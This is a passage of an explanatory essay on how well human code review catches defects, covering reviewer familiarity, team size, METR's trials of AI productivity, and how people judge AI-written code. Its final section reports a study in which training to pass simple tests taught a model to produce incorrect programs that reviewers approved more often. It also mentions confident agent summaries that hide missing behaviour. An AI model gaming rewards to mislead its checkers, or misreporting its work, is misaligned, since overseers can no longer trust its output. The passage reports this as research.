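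AI-written changes can also be far larger than the programs reviewed at Karlsruhe, where reviewers read 124 lines on average, at 118 lines an hour. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. Reading 10,000 lines at the Karlsruhe pace would take about 85 hours, so reviewers of such changes have to skim or choose what to read. Müller had no detection rate, and one measured on a short program would probably overstate the share of defects these reviewers find.

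In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Reviewing large or multi-file changes was hard for 55%, and spotting problems in plausible-looking code was hard for 51%. The survey recorded developers' opinions and did not count missed defects.

The acceptance tests in Karlsruhe were also unusually helpful. They showed students which cases had failed, and the students kept making repairs until at least 95 of 100 passed. These repairs brought programs that had started at 55% and 42% correct to the same level. A team without such tests would be left with more of the defects its partners or reviewers had missed. For that team, the difference in correctness before the final phase matters more than the similar total effort, although 42 programs were too few to show whether that difference was real.

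## Reviewers who know the code and reviewers who do not

In the first Karlsruhe experiment, every reviewer had just written a solution to the same problem. Reviewers at a company rarely have that preparation, and some have never opened the files they are checking. This complicates the rule that a second person helps most on unfamiliar work. An author may need a reviewer more when the work is new to them, but a reviewer who doesn't know the code may check it less well.

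### Understanding the change

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied how people at Microsoft review code. They watched 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams review real changes, then interviewed them. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Reviewers first had to learn what the files were for, and even a small change could require them to read much more code than it altered. Most of those surveyed (82%) also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs when reviewing outside their own code.

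The programmers also rated how much understanding each aim of code review requires. They rated finding defects highest and improving the code's readability or style far lower. A reviewer who doesn't know the code can therefore suggest a clearer name or point out an unused function, but is less likely to notice that a calculation is wrong. These answers fit the earlier assumption that unfamiliarity lowers p and raises c. Because the survey recorded opinions, it gives the direction of both effects but not their size.

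### Why few comments concern defects

Among the programmers, 44% reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects. Most of those 78 were about small logical errors, such as a special case the author had overlooked. Suggestions for improving the code made up 29% of the comments. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap between aims and results mainly to reviewers' trouble understanding the changes.

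*The End of Code Review* cites the low share as an argument against human review, along with a later Microsoft paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs". According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), that conclusion rests on a similar figure, 15% of comments.

The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, on Entropic Thoughts, correctly objects that the percentage of review comments that concern defects does not show what percentage of defects reviewers detect. Suppose a change contains one defect and the reviewer writes seven comments, one of them about the defect. Only 14% of the comments concern defects, but the detection rate is 100%. If a change contains ten defects and the reviewer's only comment points out one of them, 100% of the comments concern defects, but the detection rate is 10%.

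### Earlier work on the same file

A second Microsoft study, *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), measured how comments vary with a reviewer's history. Seven developers first rated 145 comments they had received. The researchers then labelled another 844 comments and trained a classifier on the combined set. The best sign of a useful comment was that the code's author then changed the code within one line of it. In tests, 89% of the comments that the classifier labelled useful were useful, and it identified 85% of all the useful comments.

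They then ran the classifier on about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five large projects. The ranges in the table cover the five projects.

| Reviewer's earlier work on the file | Share of comments that were useful |
|---|---|
| Never reviewed it | 32–37% |
| Reviewed it before | 65–71% |
| Reviewed it about five times or more | 70–80% |
| Never changed it | 60–67% |
| Changed it at least once | 63–74% |

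Having reviewed a file before made much more difference than having changed it. Bosu and colleagues suggest this is because many teams let newcomers review code before they change any, so someone who changes a file for the first time has usually reviewed it already. They also suggest that first-time reviewers do badly because people who don't know the design ask questions to understand it, or report problems that aren't there.

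General experience at Microsoft probably explains only a small part of the gap between first-time and repeat reviewers of a file. The share of useful comments differed by about 30 percentage points between those two groups, but in four of the five projects it rose by only 5 to 10 points over a reviewer's first year at the company.

A useful comment does not always identify a defect, because the researchers also counted remarks about spacing and naming as useful if they improved the code. Suppose a first-time reviewer asks six questions, corrects two names and finds one serious fault, while a repeat reviewer asks one question and corrects two names. The first-time reviewer's useful share is 33% and the repeat reviewer's is 67%, although only the first-time reviewer found a fault. The measure also omits defects that nobody mentioned. The doubling could come entirely from repeat reviewers asking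 fewer questions, though the programmers' survey answers make it likely that repeat reviewers also find more defects.

In the same data, comments that drew no reply, often because the author had just fixed the problem, were useful 88% of the time, compared with 51% for comments that started a discussion. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments, so they left out these silent fixes, and their 14% figure may undercount defects.

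A study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, described in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), comes closer to measuring missed defects. They found that modules were more likely to be defective if their reviewers had little experience of either writing or reviewing code in them. Poor reviews may be the cause, but a module that no reviewer knows well may also have authors who don't know it well, in which case it would contain more defects before review.

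To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign familiar and unfamiliar reviewers to changes with known defects. This is hard because familiarity takes months to build and the people who have it are busy. Participants who have never seen the code are easier to recruit. *CG-Diff* (2026) tested a tool that organises a change according to which functions call each other. Its seven participants were all new to the code, and it acknowledges that its findings may apply more to unfamiliar code than to code review in general. The code's maintainers could detect a much larger share of the defects than participants like these.

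### One, two or four reviewers

A team with no reviewer who knows the code might assign two who don't. Many developers believe that more reviewers find more bugs, an idea open-source developers express in the slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of research software engineers in which 85% agreed that review reduces bugs. The most common explanation was that more people bring more perspectives.

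Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran an experiment on a real project at Lucent Technologies, where professionals were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months, the researchers followed 88 inspections of code averaging about 300 lines each. For each inspection, they chose at random whether one, two or four reviewers would read the code and whether a second team would also inspect it. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11. The reviewers read the code separately, then met to agree on a list of defects.

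Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two, whether they worked as one team or as two separate teams. The hours spent rose with every increase in the number of reviewers.

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers measured defects found per thousand lines rather than the share of all defects found. Among inspections by a single team, 26 had two reviewers and 13 had four, too few to rule out a modest gain from the larger team. Only seven had one reviewer, because the researchers stopped using that arrangement when it found too few defects. Stopping a treatment after poor results can make it look worse than it is, because those results may be partly due to chance and there are no later ones to offset them.

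In the Lucent inspections, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading turned out to be true defects, almost the same share as among the Microsoft comments. Yet the typical inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines. A review process can therefore produce mostly remarks about style and still find a substantial number of defects.

### When both readers miss the same defects

A second reader helps only by finding defects that the first one missed. If the first finds a share p₁ of the defects, and the second finds a share p₂ of those that remain, together they find:

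p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

Suppose each reader would find 60% of the defects alone. If their misses are unrelated, p₂ is also 60%, and the second reader adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percentage points. In practice, some defects are hard for everybody. Suppose half are so obvious that every reader finds them, and half are so subtle that each reader finds only 20%. Each reader still finds 60% overall, but the second now adds only 8 points, because the first has already found all the obvious defects.

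Two reviewers can also have opposite strengths. One may find 90% of the database faults and 30% of the interface faults, while the other does the reverse. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, each reviewer finds 60% alone, but together they find 93%.

| What each reader finds | First reader | Added by second reader | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of all defects, independently | 60% | 24 points | 84% |
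| All obvious defects, 20% of subtle ones | 60% | 8 points | 68% |
| 90% of one kind and 30% of the other | 60% | 33 points | 93% |

In the earlier example of a routine change, the first review was barely worth the half-hour it took. Even the 24 points in the first row would save only about a quarter of an hour in that case.

Two reviewers who are new to the code are likely to resemble the second row, since both will find the slips anyone can see and miss the faults that only someone who knows the system would recognize. Reading habits can also lead two reviewers to miss the same defects. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research showing that reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change. Two reviewers who start with the first file will both be tired when they reach the last one.

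Lucent's data don't support this explanation of its results. In the typical inspection, no two reviewers found the same defect during the separate reading, whether the team had two members or four. Individual reviewers also found about as many defects in the larger teams as in the smaller ones. Four reviewers should therefore find nearly twice as many defects as two.

Porter and colleagues suspect that the advantage disappeared at the meetings, where larger teams rejected more of the reported issues, possibly including real defects. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the gain. A typical 300-line piece of code yielded only three or four defects, so two reviewers could easily have found none in common by chance.

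Teams can try to make reviewers look for different things. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, studied 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom who inspected code in pairs. One method used a checklist, while the other had each inspector read the code from a particular point of view, such as a tester's, and produce something from it, such as test cases or a diagram of which functions call each other. Pairs found more distinct defects with the second method, and spent less effort per defect. Different viewpoints may have reduced duplication, but producing test cases also makes people read more closely, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain.

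### Expertise against numbers

Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, argue that a review's success at detecting defects depends mainly on the individual reviewers' expertise at the task. Other researchers have cited the paper for the claim that a pair of experts does as well as any larger group. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, list it with Porter's work as research indicating that two reviewers are enough. But Sauer and colleagues used a theory of group performance to derive propositions about software reviews for others to test, so their paper does not provide a second experiment confirming the results from Lucent.

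The claim about experts is arithmetically plausible. Two experts who each find 60% of the defects independently will find 84% together. Matching that would take 12 non-experts who each find 15%, even if their misses are unrelated. The claim also has some direct support. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that when Porter and colleagues analysed both the inspection process and its inputs, the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

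Expert reviewers still have to do the reading, though. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) analysed more than 300 reviews of specifications, designs and code, and found that the number of defects detected depended mainly on how much effort reviewers put into preparing.

Expertise in reviewing is also different from familiarity with the code. The 11 reviewers at Lucent had all worked there for at least five years and had training in inspection. Six were building the compiler and five worked on other projects, so they can't have known the compiler equally well. Because the researchers drew reviewers from the whole pool at random, comparing team sizes does not show how much knowing the compiler helped.

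A specialist can be valuable without knowing the module. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) notes that specialised knowledge helps reviewers find complex problems such as race conditions, faults that appear only when operations happen in certain orders. It suggests using more than two reviewers for security-critical changes. This makes sense if each additional reviewer knows something the others don't, as in the third row of the table, but a third generalist would probably add much less.

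Open-source projects rely less on large numbers of readers than their slogan implies. Rigby and colleagues studied six large projects and found that most reviewers were experts who chose changes in their own area. They cite earlier research in which an average of only 2.35 people responded to each review of the Linux operating system.

### What a newcomer might notice

A reviewer who doesn't know the code may also question an assumption that people familiar with it have stopped noticing, but the evidence for this is slight. In all five Microsoft projects, a slightly larger share of comments were useful when they came from reviewers on other teams than when they came from the author's teammates. The difference was 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, which Bosu and colleagues consider too small to matter. Being on another team also doesn't reliably mean a reviewer is new to the code. She may have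 worked with the file for years, and the author probably had a reason for inviting her.

First-time reviewers of a file are a closer match, and their results are discouraging. When a newcomer's question exposes a mistake, the author usually changes the code nearby, and the classifier would probably label the question useful. The low share of useful comments suggests that most of their questions don't lead to such a change. The questions may still be worth asking, because one that prevents a serious failure could justify the time spent on dozens of others, and an average over all comments doesn't account for how serious each fault was.

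### When the task is new to the author and the code is new to the reviewer

When an author finds a change difficult, the reviewer is often unfamiliar with the code. If the only person who understood a module has left, both the next person to change it and the reviewer are likely to struggle. The same happens when a whole team adopts a new technology.

An invented example shows how many defects this can leave undetected. A team makes 100 changes. In 50 of them the author knows the task, and 10% of those changes contain a defect. In the other 50 the task is new to the author, and 40% contain a defect, which makes 25 defects in total. Reviewers who know the code find 60% of the defects in the changes they review, and the other reviewers find 20%. The team has enough reviewers who know the code to cover half of the changes.

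| Who reviews the changes that were new to their authors | Defects found, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who know the code | 13 |
| Reviewers assigned at random | 10 |
| Reviewers who don't know the code | 7 |

The people and the changes are the same in each row, but the best assignment finds almost twice as many defects as the worst.

The worst assignment, in which the task is new to the author and the code is new to the reviewer, also weakens the case for the popular rule of concentrating review on unfamiliar work. Review then finds a defect in 8% of changes (0.4 × 0.2), compared with 6% (0.1 × 0.6) when both are familiar with the work. The defect rate is four times as high, but review finds only a third more defects. If review takes more than a third longer, which is likely with unfamiliar code, it finds fewer defects per hour than it would on familiar changes. Reviewing the familiar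 changes is then a better use of time, unless the defects in unfamiliar work are more serious.

A team can send difficult changes to people who know the code, but those people are scarce. GitHub, a site for hosting code, lets projects name owners for particular files and automatically asks them to review changes to those files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) finds that these owners do more review work per pull request once a project adopts the system. That may leave them less time to check difficult changes.

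Always choosing the expert also keeps other developers from learning the code. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) compares ways of choosing reviewers automatically. Favouring people who would learn from the review reduced reviewers' expertise by up to 27%. A method that aimed for at least two knowledgeable developers per file raised expertise by 3% and reduced the number of files at risk from staff turnover by 28%. These figures are based on people's work histories and don't measure the defects they found. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments became more useful until they had reviewed a file about five times, then levelled off, so a team might treat a newcomer's first few reviews partly as training and have an expert read the riskier changes as well.

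When no available reviewer knows the code, the author can help by providing context and direction. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that they responded better and faster when the author did this. Pairing from the start may work even better, because the partner learns the code while helping to write it.

A developer working alone can create the same combination by asking an AI agent to change a part of the system she doesn't know. The agent may guess wrong about the project's conventions, and she doesn't know them well enough to notice.

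## Experienced developers using AI on code they know

A developer who has maintained a piece of code for years is well placed to catch an AI's mistakes in it, but she could also have written the change quickly herself, so it is less clear that the AI saves her time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether it does in a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so its results describe the assistants of that time, not the coding agents of late 2026.

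### A coin flip for each task

Sixteen open-source developers took part. They had worked on their repositories (shared code bases) for five years on average, and the repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

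The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed the pull request.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast time savings of 39% and 38%.

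The estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task looked in advance:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. Comparing the averages directly gives a slowdown of 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts.

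Since the developers could ignore the AI, anyone who judged its effect correctly should have been no slower with it than without it. The developers probably kept using it when it slowed them down because they overestimated how much it helped.

The blog post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* considers what repeats of the METR trial might find if effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Developers using AI could take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The post puts the probability that AI slowed developers down on average at between 66% and 79%, so the trial is not strong evidence about developers in general.

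### Time spent reading and correcting

The researchers had people label screen recordings to see what developers were doing. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI.

A task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes if it took 19% longer with AI. About 13 of those minutes would be spent reading and correcting, and 6 waiting. Even if reading and correcting took no time, the task would take 130 minutes. These figures are rough because the labelling started with the shorter recordings.

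Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent some of their reading time on code they then threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the solution himself.

Becker and colleagues did not measure how many defects this checking caught. A developer might reject a suggestion because it contains a wrong calculation or because it puts the code in the wrong file, so the share of rejected suggestions is not a defect detection rate. After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes making changes if they had been allowed to use AI and 9 minutes if they had not. The difference was not significant, and the time includes work such as resolving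 conflicts with other people's changes.

The trial also did not count the colleague's time. That time may matter more now, since Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents.

The trial therefore gives a rough value for c in the formula q × p × L − c, about 13 minutes on a two-hour task, but none for q or p. If a missed defect leads to 20 hours of extra work, 13 minutes of reading per task breaks even when it prevents a defect in just over one task in a hundred. So the developers could have been right to read the AI's code even if using AI made them slower.

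### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For the second half of the tasks, developers rated their previous exposure to that type of task from 1 ("never done") to 5 ("expert"). The researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high exposure. AI slowed developers down more on those tasks than on less familiar ones. It also slowed them more on tasks they could do without looking anything up.

The developers' comments fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks for the first time (these are scripts that run automatically at certain points in the work) and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

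Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, but it may be weaker. The confidence interval for the whole trial implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale. With half the tasks, the standard error would be about 0.11, and if that half were split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.22. AI's effect would have to be about 55% worse on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones for the trial to detect the difference reliably. The trial also didn't randomize familiarity, so the familiar tasks may have differed in other ways.

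The ratings concern the type of task, and all the developers already knew their code bases well. The trial therefore can't show whether AI helps newcomers to a code base more than its maintainers. On that question, Becker and colleagues rely on a contrast with earlier experiments, in which people wrote small programs from scratch and finished much faster with AI.

Other trials give only partial support. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Engineers who coded for more hours a day were faster with AI, which doesn't fit a simple rule that practised people gain less.

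*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports that in field experiments lasting several months, less experienced developers had the largest increases in completed tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The average gain was 26%, but senior developers familiar with their code base reportedly gained little or nothing. Seniority and familiarity usually go together inside a company, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

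The 26% also measures output, not time. Developers can produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. It concludes that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

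### Is this what happens in human pairs?

Lui and Chan's pairs also saved less time as they got to know their program, probably because a partner can contribute little to someone who already knows the solution. An AI assistant may have little to contribute to developers who know their code for the same reason.

When two developers pair on a familiar program, they finish about as soon as one would alone, so the second person's hours are wasted. Using an AI assistant doesn't take up a second person's time, but the developer spends her own time prompting it and checking its work, so she can finish later than she would have alone.

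METR's trial resembles pairing an expert with a fast newcomer, because the developers had to keep correcting an AI that didn't know their code. One developer said that the AI often behaved like a new contributor to the repository. Another said that it did not know which line had to stay so that older data would still work. In Lui and Chan's study, neither partner had to keep correcting the other in this way by the fourth weekend, because both knew the program.

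The time saved by using AI is:

time to do the task alone − time prompting and waiting − time reading and correcting

Suppose a maintainer could write a fix in an hour. With AI, she spends 20 minutes prompting and waiting and 50 minutes reading and correcting the code, so she loses ten minutes. A colleague new to that code would need four hours without AI. With it, he spends the same 20 minutes at first, then two hours reading and correcting because he has to learn what the code does. He saves an hour and 40 minutes, even though checking takes him more than twice as long as it takes her.

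The colleague is also less likely to notice a fault. He might save even more time by checking less, and a trial that recorded only time would show that as a larger benefit. This could partly explain the familiarity pattern in METR's trial, though it is less likely because the developers habitually read every line.

If this account is right, a more reliable AI should help maintainers because they would spend less time correcting it. Human pairs who already know the solution have less room to improve because they still share a keyboard.

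### Size, standards and tools

Large, old repositories may explain some of the slowdown. Developers said that the AI did worse in complex code, and one reported that it had made odd changes elsewhere that took time to find and remove. Size is hard to separate from familiarity, because a repository that someone has worked on for five years must be at least five years old.

The projects' high standards probably gave developers more to check. In early tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change for several of these repositories, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the formatting rules. A project with looser standards might have accepted the same code immediately. A newcomer who didn't know a strict project's rules might have submitted the code sooner and left the reviewer to point out the problems.

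Unfamiliar tools are a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others. Developers who used a comparable editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference.

More practice with Cursor may or may not have helped. The one developer recorded as having over 50 hours' experience with it was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told the researchers that he had over 100 hours' experience. Including him brings the estimated speedup for the most experienced users to roughly zero.

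Overall, the developers overestimated how much time AI would save, but they could tell which tasks suited it better. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast time savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began another trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wider use. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

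| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates differs significantly from zero, but both probably understate the time savings. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

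Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her three hours out of 20, or 15%. If she withholds those three tasks from the trial, it will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. Some developers struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but regards the new data as very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026).

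The missing tasks also make it hard to tell whether familiarity still matters, because if AI helps most with unfamiliar work, developers may have left out mainly unfamiliar tasks. Some of the new recruits' repositories were smaller and newer, and AI should have helped more there if size had caused the original slowdown. The new recruits' estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers', although the two intervals overlap widely.

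No later trial gives a reliable figure for how much time AI now saves experienced developers on code they know, but other evidence points to a substantial saving. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, partly because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing. Such estimates need caution because developers in the original trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

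Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much AI has increased researchers' output, starting from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. His central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that new code is as good as old code, so an unnoticed rise in defects would make the result too high.

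Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to make the changes merged by 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less, or built differently, without AI.

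METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, making a model-training script run faster, so that no one could withhold tasks. Participants using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had AI, so the result does not show how much time AI saves compared with working without it. A shared task also cannot show how people perform on code they have maintained for years.

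## People reviewing code written by AI

Most developers in METR's first trial said they read every line of AI-written code, but nobody counted the faults they missed. Reviewers might catch a different share of the faults in AI-written code than in a colleague's code for two reasons. They may read it more or less carefully because they know an AI wrote it, or its faults may be easier or harder to see. Experiments that change only whether a piece of code is labelled as AI-written test the first reason.

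### The same code with and without an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted faults in it, such as a wrong variable, and labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each of these passages carried the label for only some participants.

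The eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked longer at passages with the label, by about 5 seconds (a third) on a six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage. The difference was negligible on the shortest passages. The jumps stayed the same length, so participants apparently spent more time without reading more closely.

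Twenty of the 32 reviewers said they judged all the code by the same standards. The other 12 changed their criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and looked mainly at readability and consistency, while those who distrusted it focused on the logic. The same label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to notice a wrong calculation and another less likely.

Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many planted faults participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The label raised c, the cost of the review, but its effect on p, the chance of finding a defect, is unknown. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, so the extra time may have been useful. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in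 their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt.

If reviewers took 60% longer on the hard task in the earlier example, the review would take 3.2 hours instead of 2. They would then have to catch 40% of the defects instead of 25% for the review to break even.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, tested whether such labels change reviewers' opinions. They asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each review, they randomly varied whether the code's author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether the note accompanying the change disclosed AI use.

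The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but seniority did. When engineers believed a junior had written the code, they rated it as lower in quality, less readable and less secure, and rated its author as less competent. Neither label changed the number of comments they left.

Butler and colleagues cite earlier research by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no such bias. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, which may explain why Butler and colleagues found no penalty. Some participants may also have overlooked the disclosure, since it was only part of a short note.

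The two experiments are compatible, because a reviewer can look at a passage for longer and still reach the same verdict. The labels also differed, since Khojah and colleagues highlighted particular passages as written by an AI tool, while Butler and colleagues named a human author who had used one.

Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted bugs, eight in total, but the published results give ratings and numbers of comments, not the number of bugs found. A reviewer can give code a low rating for its variable names and still miss the bug. Both experiments had planted faults and randomly assigned labels, so a count of the faults found would have shown whether believing that an AI wrote the code changes p.

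### AI output with known faults

Labelling human-written code as AI-written does not give it the faults that AI systems introduce. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by three language models. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human-written code had more problems that make code hard to maintain. Those models are now old, but the comparison suggests that reviewers who learned to check human-written code may look for the wrong faults in AI-written code.

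Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well people judge AI output when the right answer is known. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and asked whether the assertion correctly described what the function does. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. The researchers had one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions.

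One function returns the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1], but the incorrect assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised it as right.

Overall, participants recognised 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 73.9% of the correct ones, wrongly rejecting the other 26%. A coin toss would reject half of each, so participants did somewhat better than chance.

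Suppose 20 out of 100 assertions are wrong. At these rates, reviewers would approve 69, of which about 10 would be wrong, so the share of wrong assertions would fall from 20% before review to 15% among those approved. They would reject the other 31, about 21 of which would be correct. The formula q × p × L − c includes false alarms only as wasted time, but with two false alarms per real fault caught, that time could be a large part of c.

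Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Slower reading may help people find faults, but people who suspect a fault may also take extra time to confirm it. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud, and they often looked for a counterexample after they had begun to doubt an assertion. Telling reviewers to slow down might therefore help less than the difference in times suggests.

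Most of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English. On average, explanations did not make participants' judgements more accurate. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, 54% of judgements were right, compared with 63% without an explanation, although the researchers did not establish that this difference was more than chance. Participants were significantly more confident with the incomplete explanation. Coding agents usually submit a summary with their changes, and *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) notes that a confident summary can accompany a change that lacks required behaviour.

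Kaufman and colleagues chose short pieces of code that people could judge without knowing a larger system. Older language models wrote the assertions, and half of them were wrong, probably a much higher share than reviewers see at work. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how many defects reviewers find in a coding agent's pull request.

### Faults that reviewers are less likely to check for

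An AI system's code can also become harder to review without getting worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested training that rewards a model for output people are likely to approve. They had noticed that people often check a program by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded a small model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

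Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written by the model before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The training hardly increased the share of programs that were correct, but the share the students approved rose by 14 percentage points. They accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it.

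| Reviewers | What they judged | Average time | Faulty items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 programmers (Kaufman and colleagues) | Single assertions | About 2 minutes | 49% |
| 10 students (Wen and colleagues) | Programs, before the training | 9.0 minutes | 70% |
| The same 10 students | Programs, after the training | 9.3 minutes | 52% |

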